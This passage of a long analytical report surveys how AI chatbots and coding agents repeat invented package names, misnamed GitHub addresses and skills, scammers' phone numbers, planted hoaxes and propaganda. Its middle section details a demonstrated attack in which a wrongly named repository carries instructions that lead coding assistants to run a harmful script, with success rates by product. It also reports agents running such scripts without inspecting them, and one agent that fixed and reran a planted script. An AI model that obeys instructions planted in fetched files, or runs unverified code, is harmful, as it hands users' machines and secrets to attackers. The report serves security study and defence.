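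The figure is lower in everyday use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran controlled tests of the four companies' models. Using the categories of Rao and colleagues, they found that only 1–2% of cited addresses were invented. Some of these came from the assistants' own search results, which suggests that the method sometimes counts a real page as invented because it has gone offline and was never archived. The method can also miss invented addresses. If an attacker has registered an invented domain, the address loads normally and isn't counted, just as an invented package name isn't counted once someone registers it.

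Neither study separates invented domains from invented paths. If about a tenth of the invented addresses had invented domains, as in Unit 42's classification, then at a rate of 1–2% an outsider could register the domain in roughly one or two of every 1,000 cited addresses. This is only a rough guess, since citing a source is a different task from finding a login page.

Netcraft studied login pages again in June 2026, this time with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in about 50 of 2,905 answers (1.7%). Malicious links made up 0.28% of all 20,706 links, and Perplexity returned the most. Every malicious link led to a live page that attackers controlled. One of these pages, the first link in a Copilot answer, imitated the Wells Fargo login page.

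Comparing these percentages with the 34% from 2025 can't show that the problem has shrunk, because the earlier test counted domains that did not belong to the brand, nearly all of them inactive, while the later one counted links to active attacks. Netcraft's second article doesn't give the number of links that led to unregistered domains. The later test also covered some of the world's largest banks and retailers, and so left out the smaller companies that had fared worst before.

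Smaller brands did badly again when the company Podqi tested chatbots with shopping questions about roughly 151 brands, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. "Risky" broadly covers imitations of real retailers, revived sites of defunct ones and sellers of knock-off goods. Of the answers that showed such a shop, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. Questions about a brand's regional website were especially likely to bring up risky shops. These questions, like many of Unit 42's prompts, are worded as if the site exists, but here the search engine may find a real page that a scammer has built to fit the question.

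Netcraft expects attackers to put more effort into pages designed for AI search than into registering domains that models might invent. This is plausible because an attacker who registers an invented domain has to wait for a model to produce that exact name, while a planted page can appear in answers to many differently worded questions.

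## Agents that download what they have misnamed

When a chatbot invents a package name, the reader still has to copy the name, run a command and deal with any error message, and may become suspicious at any of these points. An agent handles all of these steps itself, downloading whatever it finds under the name it came up with and often running it, so the person may see only the finished job. Durnas points out that when agents can install packages without confirmation, the check a human would normally make "is gone".

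People also trust agents differently from chatbots. Someone using a chatbot can accept the structure of a program and still look up each package it uses, which is the kind of specific trust Lee and See recommended. With an agent, the person mostly decides once, when setting its permissions, and that decision covers every name the agent comes up with, whether it belongs to a famous tool or to a project that appeared last month.

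The human check was never very strong, though. The npx tool, which comes with npm, asks whether to proceed, then downloads and runs a package in one step. In July 2025 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, followed a project's documentation and typed an npx command for a package that did not exist. In *npx Confusion*, he describes searching for similar mistakes and registering 128 unclaimed names that appeared in instructions and scripts. By January 2026 these packages had been downloaded 121,539 times. Scanners and copying services usually download each new release 60 to 100 times, so if each package had one release, they would account for only about a tenth of the total.

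The npx prompt does not show who published a package or when, and Eriksen says that everyone just types "y". That is an impression, since download counts can't show who answered the prompt. But Eriksen discovered the problem only because a command failed and a person wondered what would happen if someone registered the name. An agent that gets the same error may try something else instead.

### One invented name in 237 repositories

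On 14 January 2026 Eriksen registered the npm package name react-codeshift, which nobody had claimed before. By then, 237 GitHub repositories (project folders) contained commands to run it. The name combines two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, which both rewrite JavaScript code automatically.

Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces all 237 to a single upload on 17 October 2025, when a developer added 47 AI-written skills, which are text files of instructions for agents, to a public collection. At least two contained react-codeshift commands with realistic options. Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed the files. The evidence that a model invented the name is circumstantial but fairly good, because the files were AI-written and the package had never existed. Eriksen doesn't report testing whether a model would produce the name again.

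None of the repositories was a major project, and about 100 were forks (copies of a whole project) that still had the file in its original place. One user had copied it into more than 30 other projects. Someone translated it into Japanese, and someone else replaced npx with a rival tool but kept the package name. Most people probably copied a large collection that happened to include the command, so the figure of 237 is a poor measure of how many chose to use it.

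Copying still changed the risk, because the name no longer had to recur in a model's answers. An attacker who registers an ordinary invented name needs models to keep producing it, and the next version of a model may not. Once the name is in a skill, any agent that loads the file and follows it will request the same package, whichever company made the model. Correcting the original file doesn't correct the copies. Someone who searches for the name to check it may find hundreds of files that use it and take them as confirmation. Later models could also learn the name if developers include these files in training text.

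The package had about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen registered it, and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen says that unused packages normally get no downloads after the first day and concludes that the later ones came from agents. This is plausible, since the commands were in files written for agents, but 12 downloads are not much evidence, and some may have come from people trying the command or from a slow scanner. Ordinary mistakes in documentation have so far led to many more installs than this invented name did. One of the 128 names in Eriksen's other study, a shortened form of a real package's name, had 3,994 downloads in a single week.

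Eriksen calls the case slopsquatting in practice, though the package is a harmless placeholder, like Lanyado's. If downloads continued at the rate of those five days, an attacker who had registered the name first would have had almost 900 downloads in a year.

### Wrong names in companies' own instructions

Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt on their websites, with a short description of their software and installation instructions for agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, researchers from the company Pandex checked 8,565 of these files in 2026 and found 237 faulty references to packages or web domains. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that 120 of the 6,214 sites in the study, or about 2%, pointed to something that nobody had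 registered.

The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded harmless packages that sent back a signal when installed. The first signal came four minutes after the packages went live. Dozens more followed, including some from inside large companies. The agents that installed the packages included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. These signals are better evidence than the react-codeshift downloads because they came from machines that had run the code.

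It is weaker evidence about invented names, because TechRadar lists hallucinated documentation as only one possible source of the errors, alongside human mistakes, copying errors and packages that their owners had renamed or abandoned. The agents may have accurately copied a wrong name, in which case a model that never invented names would have installed the same package.

Pandex also found that someone had already used one such name for real malware. An article on a Japanese security news site, *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認* (三村, 2026), connects that malicious npm package with Clerk, which sells sign-in software. *Trust Me, Import This* shows that attackers can also cause the error deliberately, by tampering with instruction files so that coding agents name the wrong package.

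### What agents misname without any interference

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied errors that agents make on their own. They looked at code projects on GitHub and skills on ClawHub, a public store with more than 56,000 skills for the personal assistant OpenClaw and related products. In the attack they call "adversarial hallusquatting", an attacker registers a wrong name that agents tend to produce and leaves instructions there for the agent, a form of prompt injection. This attack targets the agent itself, whereas slopsquatting usually targets the software that a model helps to write.

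A GitHub address contains the names of the project and the account that owns it. People tend to remember only the project, so the agent has to supply the owner. Spira and colleagues asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the addresses of 15 projects, 100 times each, without giving them search tools. The models got the owner wrong in 92.4% of answers for the ten projects from 2025, and in 0.9% for the five projects from 2013 to 2018.

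This is probably because most of the new projects appeared too late to be in the models' training text. Every project that a model identified correctly was older than that model's official training cutoff. Popularity may also have mattered. Each of the old projects had more than 180,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, while the most popular new one had about 51,000. The comparison therefore can't show how models would do on an old but obscure project.

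Most of these errors were useless to an attacker, often because the wrong address named an account that already belonged to someone. Only 27% of the answers about new projects gave an address that an outsider could have registered, ranging from 2.8% to 58% by project. The models also gave an average of about 30 different addresses in 100 attempts at the same new project. Even so, 27% is far higher than the 4–5% of package mentions that Churilov's models invented, mainly because Spira and colleagues deliberately chose projects that the models were unlikely to know.

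The assistants misnamed skills for a different reason. ClawHub gives each skill a readable title and a separate identifier, and the two can be quite different. Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills by title, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 trials (91%), it settled on an identifier that belonged to no skill. Copying the title exactly from the catalogue did not prevent this.

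Spira and colleagues picked skills with the kinds of names that assistants had already got wrong, so the 91% does not describe ClawHub as a whole. But the problem also affects popular skills. One of the 14 was the second most downloaded on ClawHub, with 212,000 installs. Four models tried to install it ten times each and never chose the right identifier. In 38 of the 40 trials, they chose the same unregistered one.

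### Looking the name up first

The clearest difference between agents that got a GitHub project's address right and those that got it wrong was whether they had searched the web. Spira and colleagues tested this with Cursor CLI, a coding assistant that people control by typing commands.

| | Right address | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| Searched first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| Did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

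The agents chose when to search, so this was not a controlled experiment, and they might have searched more often for projects that were easier to find. That is unlikely to be the main explanation for a gap this large. The models mostly had no memory of the right answer, so they could get it only by searching.

Some models searched far more reliably than others. On the ten new projects, four models from Google and OpenAI searched in 59% to 99% of runs and gave a wrong address in 1.5% to 8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% and made no errors in 155 usable runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31%, and it gave a wrong address only in the runs where it did not search, and in all of them.

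Google's coding assistant, Gemini CLI, searched in about 15% of runs. In 43% of runs it gave no usable address, and 82% of the addresses it gave were wrong. Comparing it with Cursor CLI, Spira and colleagues conclude that the application is the critical variable. But Gemini CLI was running an older Gemini model than the ones they tested in Cursor CLI, so the difference could come from the model, the application or both.

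Small changes in wording also changed how often the agents searched, in opposite directions for different models. When the user told the agent to fetch a project, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and Sonnet in 21%. When the user asked it to write out the command for fetching the project, Gemini's rate fell to 2% and Sonnet's rose to 49%. Someone could use the same agent safely for weeks, then phrase a request differently and get an address the agent had guessed.

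Searching did not always help. One of the new projects shares its name with others, and Gemini gave the wrong address for it in 55% of runs despite searching every time. When several real projects share a name, the agent also needs a way to tell which one the user means.

### From a wrong download to an attack

To test the whole attack, Spira and colleagues chose a recent project that lets people use Apple's AirPods with other companies' devices. They registered a wrong address that models often gave for the project and put a copy of the real project there. They then asked each of six coding assistants to fetch the project 20 times. On their own test machine, they altered the downloaded files to include instructions to run a harmful script.

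| Coding assistant | Fetched the wrong project | Ran the planted script | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Cline | 11 of 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Cursor | 7 of 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Gemini CLI | 10 of 20 | 4 | 20% |

In a second version, the planted text was meant to make an assistant misuse its own tools. This worked in 20% of trials with Cursor and 35% with Gemini CLI.

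Assistants that fetched the wrong project more often did not always run its script more often. Cursor CLI fetched the wrong project in 17 trials but ran the script in only six, while Copilot Chat fetched it in seven and ran the script every time. Some assistants read the downloaded files immediately. Others read them only after the user asked an ordinary follow-up question, such as how to run the project, which gave the user a little more time to notice the mistake. According to Spira and colleagues, no coding assistant refused to run the script because of its contents. One agent corrected an error in a planted script and reran it until it worked.

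Spira and colleagues tested three personal assistants, OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, with ten trials for each combination of product, model and attack type. The overall success rate ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the combination. The lowest rate came from OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Codex, which chose the wrong skill in all ten trials but ran the hidden code in only four. GPT-5.4 Codex was the only model that fully inspected a skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused to continue.

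The percentages are uncertain because there were so few trials. Windsurf's 13 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 85%, and Gemini CLI's four in 20 with a rate from about 6% to 44%. Even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%. The results are therefore too imprecise for a detailed ranking of the coding assistants. The AirPods project was also an easy target, because five of the six models gave the same wrong address for it in at least 76% of answers when they had no search tools.

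Spira and colleagues only demonstrated this attack. The names they registered led only to working copies of the real resources, and they removed them after the study, so they did not test whether GitHub or ClawHub would have detected malicious versions. They cite another study that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. Harmful uploads do get through, then, but this doesn't show that anyone chose a name because agents get it wrong. Pandex's later findings don't show this either, since the names in that study came from published instructions.

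### How vendors responded

Spira and colleagues reported the problem to the companies and projects involved, and most replied that it fell outside their security programmes. GitHub said it was not a security risk, because anyone may create a project under an available name. Cursor and OpenAI said their bug-bounty programmes did not cover it. Anthropic said that its programme excludes hallucinations and that the products belonged to other companies. xAI referred the researchers to its safety team, which said it was processing such reports for evaluation. NanoClaw's developers said its isolated environment had contained the damage, as designed.

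These replies are partly about who pays for bug reports, and a serious problem may not qualify for a reward. Some vendors did consider changes. Google passed the report to a product team, and Cline said it would think about warnings or other safeguards. ClawHub agreed that wrong identifiers are a risk for agents but argued that its security checks would block malicious uploads. It was considering reserving high-risk names and making assistants verify a skill before installing it.

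OpenClaw rejected the report, saying that the attack depends on "a trusted operator installing attacker-controlled skill content". Under its security policy, an operator who installs a skill is trusting it with whatever it does afterwards. But in the experiments, the user asked for a legitimate skill by its title and the assistant chose a different one, so the policy treats the assistant's mistake as the user's decision.

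## Fraud and promotion planted where models look for answers

An attacker who plants a page only needs the model to find it, unlike one who registers an invented name, who needs the model to make a mistake about that name. For example, a chatbot asked for an airline's telephone number may search the web, find a page that lists a scammer's number, and copy the number correctly, so its only error is its choice of page.

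One common accuracy test compares a search-backed answer with the page it cites, so an answer copied from a planted page would pass. Training a model to remember more facts would help only a little against planted pages, because chatbots often search for details that change or that few pages mention.

The attacker's motive is much clearer here than in the cases of invented names, because someone who publishes a phone number as an airline's and then answers calls as the airline is acting deliberately. It is harder to tell how often AI answers include pages with such numbers and how many victims found the number through an AI answer.

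### Fake customer-service numbers

Alex Rivlin needed a shuttle to a cruise ship in 2025. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) reports that he couldn't find Royal Caribbean's number in its app, so he searched Google and called a number that he says an AI Overview had highlighted. The person who answered knew the prices and pickup points of Royal Caribbean's shuttles in Venice, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. The next day, two false charges appeared on his card. The newspaper's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, a search analyst, then found Google and ChatGPT giving the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess.

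Scammers were planting fake customer service numbers online before AI answers existed. They write on review sites and message boards that a number belongs to a company, and a search engine may treat the repetition as a sign that the claim is true. Ovide (2024), in *Don't trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, found apparent impostors of Delta and Coinbase in a prominent part of Google's results. People who knew Google well told her they had needed about 22 minutes to get it to highlight a bogus business number.

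In July 2025 the security company ZeroFox warned in *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* that scammers were escalating existing campaigns by using the same methods to influence language models. The scammers had put PDF files with fake numbers on university and government websites, and matching text on sites where anyone can post, such as Goodreads. ZeroFox argues that the matching text made the model more likely to treat the claims as credible.

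In December, another security company, Aurascape (2025), documented specific cases in which Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews gave out fake airline numbers. It traced the planted text to hacked government and university sites, WordPress blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. Aurascape believed this was the "first real-world campaign" to make AI systems recommend such numbers, but it probably wasn't, since the ZeroFox warning and Rivlin's case were both months older. Gizmodo points out that the models were repeating what they retrieved, and that the scammers had not corrupted the models themselves.

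In the most recent count, a system used by three Israeli researchers had detected active campaigns against 374 brands by September 2026, mostly airlines, travel platforms and banks (Globes, *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, 2026). Callers reached a professional-sounding call centre that offered to help with real tasks but charged far more than the official rates. Some of these operations may therefore resemble dishonest travel agencies more than card thieves. Thousands of new posts appeared every day, and archived copies still supplied the phone numbers after websites deleted the originals.

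Companies sometimes make fraud easier by making their phone numbers hard to find. Swiggy, an Indian food-delivery company, has no official customer-care phone line, but Tech Edition (2025) reports that Google's AI Mode listed numbers when asked for one. This is an unusual data void, because nearly every page that offers a number is wrong.

### What a single answer leaves out

A list of search results shows where each claim comes from, so a reader can see that a phone number appears on an unfamiliar site, that the airline's own site is two lines below, or that two pages disagree. An AI Overview merges the pages into what Morris, in *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers*, calls a single, coherent answer. Morris was writing about a Wired investigation that also found fake support numbers in Google's summaries. Links may still accompany the answer, but the reader no longer has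 to choose among them.

Telephone numbers are especially hard to judge without that context. A web address usually contains a name that a careful reader can compare with the company's, but a toll-free number doesn't show who owns it. The caller's next chance to notice something wrong is during the call, when a practised impostor is already answering their questions.

The old list was not a reliable safeguard either, as Ovide's examples show. Some of its cues can also mislead. A PDF on a hacked university site appears in the results under the university's address, which makes it look more trustworthy than a scammer's own page would. Agreement between sources can also be misleading. Dan Lasker, one of the Israeli researchers, told Globes that people trust a number completely when an AI presents it as fact and several sources support it. If one scammer wrote all of those sources, a reader who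 sees only the summary can't easily tell.

### Losses and frequency

Most evidence of losses comes from individual stories. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, tells of Marcia Hannon, who was arranging flights for six travellers in their 70s and 80s. The number on their Swiss International Air Lines tickets was disconnected, and 47 people were ahead of her in the airline's online chat. She called a number she found through Google and signed a card authorisation form with the airline's logo.

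| Company the caller wanted | Amount | Where the number came from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Caribbean | $768 agreed by phone | An AI Overview, according to the caller | Caller got the false charges reversed |
| Swiss International Air Lines | $4,500 | Google, type of result not stated | American Express flagged the charge as suspicious |
| Swiggy | More than $3,000 | Google, but accounts differ on whether its AI supplied the number | Not reported |

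Tech Edition writes only that the 65-year-old Swiggy caller had searched on Google, whereas The Free Press Journal's *Warning* (2025) attributes the phone number to Google's AI. The same scam also works through ordinary search results, so a victim's statement that "Google" gave them a number doesn't establish whether it came from AI.

Couch-Friedman, a consumer advocate, regularly hears from travellers who have lost thousands of dollars after calling a false number from Google, and writes that banks are becoming less willing to refund them. People who ask an advocate for help have usually failed to get their money back elsewhere, so these cases are probably worse than average.

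None of the published figures measures the share of AI answers that contain a scammer's number. Scammers targeted the 374 brands, but their numbers may not have appeared in AI answers about those brands. The 36% in the title of Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* is a rate for wrong numbers, which may be outdated, belong to a different department or be made up by the model. The closest measurement is Netcraft's test of login questions, in which 1.7% of answers contained a malicious link.

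Checking would be worthwhile even at a rate well below that. If a call to a scammer costs $1,000 on average and looking up the number on the company's own site takes $1 worth of time, checking is worth the time when more than one answer in 1,000 contains a scammer's number. These figures are invented, but for someone about to read out a card number, the real loss would have to be far smaller to change the conclusion.

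Failing to reproduce a bad answer is weak evidence that the problem is gone. Gizmodo ran some quick tests after Aurascape's announcement and got no fake numbers. But if a scammer's number appears in one answer out of 20, ten independent attempts will all miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

### What the companies said and changed

Google told The Washington Post in 2025 that AI Overviews effectively directed people to official information for common searches. It said it had acted on several of the numbers the newspaper identified and was working on broader improvements for "rarer queries like these". OpenAI said that many of the pages with the false cruise number appeared to be gone, but that ChatGPT could take time to update after a site removed them.

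Two search specialists interviewed for the same article wanted Google to go further. Lily Ray of the marketing firm Amsive said it would be safer not to show AI Overviews at all when people search for a business's phone number. She and Blumenthal also said Google should take numbers only from the databases of vetted business information it already has.

Perplexity seems to have become more cautious, at least about one airline. When Gizmodo asked for Emirates' phone number, the chatbot declined to give one, warned that many of the numbers online belonged to third-party agencies, and directed the reporter to the airline's website. This answer avoids sending customers to scammers, but it doesn't help those who have already failed to find a number on the website.

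On 15 May 2026 Google stated in its documentation that its spam policies also cover AI-generated answers in Search. PPC Land (2026) notes that this added no new rules. The planted PDFs already broke the existing ones, which prohibited pages that hackers add to other people's sites. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. This hurts a company that wants lasting traffic, but a scammer who has hacked one university's site can move to another.

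In September 2026 the Israeli researchers said they had reported their findings to both companies. According to Globes, Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for its rewards programme for security reports. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. These are partly decisions about who gets paid, like the vendors' replies about agents that fetch the wrong project. But OpenAI's reason would exclude almost any attack that succeeds only some of the time. Several of the impersonated companies also declined to act, on the grounds that nobody had broken into their systems.

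More than a year after Rivlin's call, Couch-Friedman wrote that AI Overviews and AI Mode were still presenting scammers' numbers as official ones.

### An invented hot-dog championship

Researchers can plant a harmless falsehood on a web page and trace it into AI answers. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent about 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and published it on his personal website. He made up a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first, ahead of invented reporters and some real ones who had agreed to take part.

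Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking as fact, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. On 24 February, after Germain had revealed the trick, The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported that it still worked on AI Overviews.

The test was easy because, as Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* observes, Google's data showed practically no searches for its subject, so there was nothing to compete with. In an interview, Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a second test, for which he had published a page about traffic police who were good with hula hoops. The interviewer typed in the page's title and immediately got an AI Overview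 that praised two officers who don't exist. Hardly anyone would search for that without having heard of the page. The tests show that one page can be enough when no other pages compete with it, but they don't show how many it would take to displace a well-known fact.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried the same trick and failed. She published an article that put her first in a later contest, but the chatbot she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. Germain thinks this happened mainly because more pages supported his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the ranking to explain that it was false. If he is right, exposing a planted claim can strengthen it, because a system that counts mentions may treat a report of a hoax as confirmation. One failed attempt can't establish this, and Google or OpenAI may have changed something in the meantime.

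### A disease that does not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, ran a more elaborate test. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* explains that her team invented "bixonimania", an eyelid condition supposedly caused by screens. In early 2024 they described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers posted online before other scientists review them.

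The team left many clues that the disease was a joke. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers includes the sentence "This entire paper is made up." By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it.

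Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, which can lead a model to accept that it exists. Others came from questions about eyelid discolouration and blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says a plain description of red eyelids first led to ordinary suggestions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A patient with sore eyes was therefore much less likely to hear about bixonimania than a summary of the test might suggest.

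She designed the test to follow a falsehood into training data through a public archive of web pages that many developers use. But the April 2024 answers came at most a few months after the planted texts appeared, which is probably too soon for a released model to have learned from them. Copilot also searches the web, so retrieval is a likelier explanation for at least some of the early answers.

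The preprint server has since removed both papers, but that corrects only the answers that came from retrieval. Scientific American and Smithsonian magazine suggest that chatbots might still have offered the diagnosis in 2025, but the only answers they give dates for are from April 2024, so it isn't clear when each chatbot stopped doing so.

People repeated the invention too. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, reports that three researchers at an institute in India cited the preprints as real in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal later retracted the paper. Osmanovic Thunström says the citation made the disease more credible to the models, since a reviewed paper now mentioned it, but she doesn't describe comparing their answers before and after. It is also not known whether the three researchers first found the disease through a chatbot, a search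 engine or some other source. They evidently had not read the preprints closely, a problem that was around long before AI.

### Where legitimate promotion ends

Companies have a reason to do what Germain did. In his Scientific American interview, he mentions a study of questions about which product is best. In roughly 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself above its competitors. He also found AI answers that drew on a fake study published by the seller of a medical product, and others that took financial advice from sponsored articles.

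The 44% measures how often ChatGPT cites such posts, not how much they change its recommendations. A model may cite a company's list and still recommend a competitor, or recommend a company it would have named anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would have to ask the same model the same questions with and without the post in its search results. Germain's own test didn't need this comparison because he invented the hot-dog champions on his page, so a model could not have named them without it.

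Trying to appear in AI answers is a legitimate business, often called generative engine optimisation. Much of it is writing clear pages that answer customers' questions. Aurascape found that scammers also used simple question-and-answer formats that models can easily quote, so a page's format is little help in telling a scam from a legitimate page.

Google defines spam as techniques meant to deceive users or to manipulate its systems into featuring something prominently, and since May 2026 the definition has explicitly included attempts to manipulate AI responses. Hidden text, mass-produced pages of little value and undisclosed paid links count as spam. A medical site may not host an outsider's "best casinos" page just to benefit from the site's reputation. But a news site may publish a freelancer's cooking articles with links that earn it a commission, if its editors oversee the articles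 and it labels the links.

None of Google's examples clearly prohibits a company from openly ranking itself first on its own website, although the general definition is broad enough to cover some cases. Someone who visits the page can see who wrote the ranking and discount it, as people do with advertisements. If an AI answer repeats the ranking without mentioning the author, it becomes misleading. Rules about what companies may publish can't fully solve this, because the company disclosed that it wrote the ranking and the AI answer left that out.

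### Software packages that appeal to coding agents

Planted sources can also target software agents. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink. Over seven months from September 2025, its researchers found more than 300 versions of 60 packages, nearly all on npm. The packages were real, so the attackers didn't have to predict a name that a model would invent.

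The campaign used two layers of packages. Those in the first layer offered useful functions for cryptocurrency software and contained no malicious code. Each depended on many other packages, most of them popular and legitimate, but one was malicious and stole passwords and other secrets. A developer or agent that inspected only the first package would have found working code and thorough documentation.

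This arrangement also protected the attackers' earlier work. When npm removed one of the malicious packages on 7 October 2025, they published the same code under a new name that day and soon updated a first-layer package to use it. They made a similar switch in November, on the day another security company reported on part of the campaign. They later hid the malicious code in compiled files, which are harder to inspect. These changes are direct evidence that attackers adapt to what defenders check, at least when the defender is a registry or a security company.

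ReversingLabs found two cases of AI agents apparently using the packages. In January 2026, a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post about their work, that one of the first-layer packages had a function it needed. On 28 February, somebody added the same package to openpaw-graveyard, an automated cryptocurrency trader. The project's history lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author of that change. Pezo says the change gave the attackers access to users' wallets and funds, but he gives no amount stolen.

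The co-author label shows that Claude helped with the change, but not who chose the package, since the developer could have asked for it by name. The record of the developer's conversation with Claude would show who chose it. Zora's post comes closer to giving an agent's reason, but a bot's explanation of its own choice may be inaccurate.

Evidence that the attackers had agents in mind is weaker still. In the main text, Pezo writes that the number of packages and their boastful documentation suggest that the real targets "might have been" coding agents. The questions and answers at the end of the article describe the packages, without qualification, as engineered to appeal to agents. Pezo also writes that the group's packages have been more successful at fooling agents than at fooling humans, but gives no figures for either.

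Good documentation persuades people as well. The attackers' documentation may be a by-product of using a language model to write much of the code, since models tend to produce long, confident documentation without being asked. One package's instructions still contained a question from the model about whether to disguise them too. Pezo points out that attackers can test their bait on a model before they publish it, which they can't easily do with human victims, but he doesn't report evidence that this group did.

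ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. Its evidence includes the hosting service, the focus on cryptocurrency, how the attackers organised their servers, and overlaps with earlier campaigns. The last two are stronger because many criminals use the same hosting service and target cryptocurrency.

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* concerns a different group with a confusingly similar name, Stardust Chollima, also known as Sapphire Sleet. It links the group, with medium confidence, to malicious code in four npm packages and doesn't mention PromptMink. MeriTalk dates the findings to 29 July 2026, and Amazon revised its text on 11 August. In three of the four cases, the attackers deceived a trusted maintainer and then published a malicious update to a genuine package. One of these was axios,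 which has more than 100 million downloads a week. A model that recommended axios on the day of the malicious update would have given advice that was normally correct, and a user who checked the package's name, age and popularity would have found nothing wrong.

AWS calls slopsquatting an "emerging technique" but gives no example of an attack. It has seen other attackers split malicious code across several packages that look harmless individually, much as PromptMink did. Amazon also expects attackers to hide instructions in packages more often, to get AI code reviewers to approve the packages.

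## Propaganda and questions with few reliable sources

Propagandists have much the same reason as scammers and advertisers to put pages where chatbots look for answers. The best-known suspected case is Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a network of websites. The sites only republish articles from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, which they translate by machine and post under web addresses aimed at particular countries, languages or politicians. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

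*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the US non-profit American Sunlight Project, counts 97 sites and estimates that they published more than 3.6 million articles a year. The estimate is rough because it scales up a 48-hour count from ten randomly chosen sites, and one Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in that sample. The true figure is probably higher because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

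Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and the typical Telegram channel linked to the network had eight subscribers. The sites have no search function, and scrolling sometimes doesn't work.

### Who are the sites for?

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the articles are probably meant for the programs that index pages for search engines and collect text for training models. It called this tactic "LLM grooming". It suggested that the operators may also want to saturate the web so that the articles reach people and reference works such as Wikipedia, to exploit people's tendency to believe a claim they have seen several times, or both.

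This evidence of intent is all indirect. A cheap automated project that failed to find an audience would also have clumsy pages and few readers, and search-engine optimisation attracts people as well as machines. The evidence from timing is doubtful too. The American Sunlight Project argues that the network began in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, but a footnote in its report dates the network's founding to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

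Other Russian propagandists have stated the aim openly. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Better evidence comes from 73 leaked documents of the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, the documents describe plans to influence chatbots through imitation encyclopedias, news sites and think tanks. A project for Germany was to have about 200,000 pages. The company built at least three encyclopedia-style sites, which their hosting provider later blocked. The documents make the grooming hypothesis more plausible, but they come from a different operator than Pravda's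 and don't show why Pravda was built.

### A third of answers or a twentieth

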